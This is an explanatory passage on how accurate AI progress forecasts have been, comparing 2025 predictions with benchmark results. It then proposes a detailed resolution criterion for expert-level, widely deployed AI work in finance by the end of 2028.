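In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying mainly on the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but depends partly on self-reports.

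### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

The best recent record of AI forecasts comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most worked in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
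| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI developers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but badly on both questions about the wider world, guessing too high on one and too low on the other. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence of whose long-term date is right.

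The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have tended to underestimate AI test scores. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score meant solving five of only 15 problems, so the percentages exaggerate the miss. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, and most biosecurity experts had expected AI to match top virologists at troubleshooting years later than it did. Even Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she considered that much too low.

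The AI Futures Project has made the opposite mistake, predicting faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75%. The group's dates also change a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Both assessments could be right if progress has accelerated since the summer, but the evidence for the acceleration is mostly not public, unlike the evidence for the slower pace.

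The panel's forecast of 2050 is probably too late for AI to beat strong professionals on most well-specified computer tasks, because such panels have often underestimated AI test results. That record is a much weaker reason to change the panel's forecast for every occupation, since no forecast about a threshold that broad can be checked yet.

### A resolution criterion for finance

A narrower question would let forecasters find out sooner who was right. The table shows one way to decide whether AI has achieved "expert-level work in finance, deployed at scale by the end of 2028". The first six rows define the capability and the last two define deployment.

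| Part | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Range of tasks | The computer-based tasks of US financial and investment analysts, as O*NET lists them |
| Test | 100 unpublished tasks in four variants each, weighted by analysts' working hours. Some contain an important problem that the request doesn't mention. The testers sell neither AI nor training data |
| Reference human | The fifth best of 49 analysts with at least five years' experience, drawn at random from the profession and working with their usual tools but without generative AI |
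| Quality bar | At least two of three senior analysts, who don't know who did the work, would send it to a client unchanged |
| Reliability | The AI passes all four variants of at least as many tasks as the reference analyst passes on one variant each, and makes a serious error in at most 1% of attempts |
| Cost and human help | No more than the analyst's pay for the task, with no help after the request |
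| Share of firms | At least half of US finance and insurance firms with 100 or more employees use a system that passed the test every week, and use most of its results without redoing them |
| Data source | A Census Bureau survey of October to December 2028, published by 30 June 2029. If there is none, a random-sample survey of at least 500 such firms |

The fifth best of 49 people is at about the 90th percentile of the profession (45/50). If each task takes two hours and analysts cost $100 an hour, the human baseline alone would cost about $980,000. Using fewer analysts would cost less but make the estimate of the 90th percentile less reliable. The reliability rule is deliberately stricter for the AI than for the analyst, because a firm that stops redoing the AI's work needs it to handle small changes in the request.

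Under this criterion, Claude Opus 5's perfect score against 12 accountants wouldn't count, because it covered only four tasks, in a different occupation. The Census Bureau's current question wouldn't show whether the deployment part was met, because it counts any use of AI in the past two weeks. The survey would need a new question that names the systems that passed and asks what firms do with the results.

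Deployment is the harder part to achieve by 2028. About 34% of finance and insurance businesses used AI for any purpose in the spring of 2026. If that share rises by eight percentage points a year, roughly the recent rate for all businesses, it will be about 55% at the end of 2028. Adoption is higher among larger firms, but the criterion requires much more than occasional use. If a system first passed the test in autumn 2028, firms would also have only weeks to buy and approve it.

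Forecasters should give one probability that AI passes the test in time and another that enough firms use it if it does. Someone who puts these at 70% and 25% should give the combined question 17.5%. If neither survey takes place, the capability question can still resolve, but the combined question should be void, because missing data wouldn't show that firms weren't using AI.
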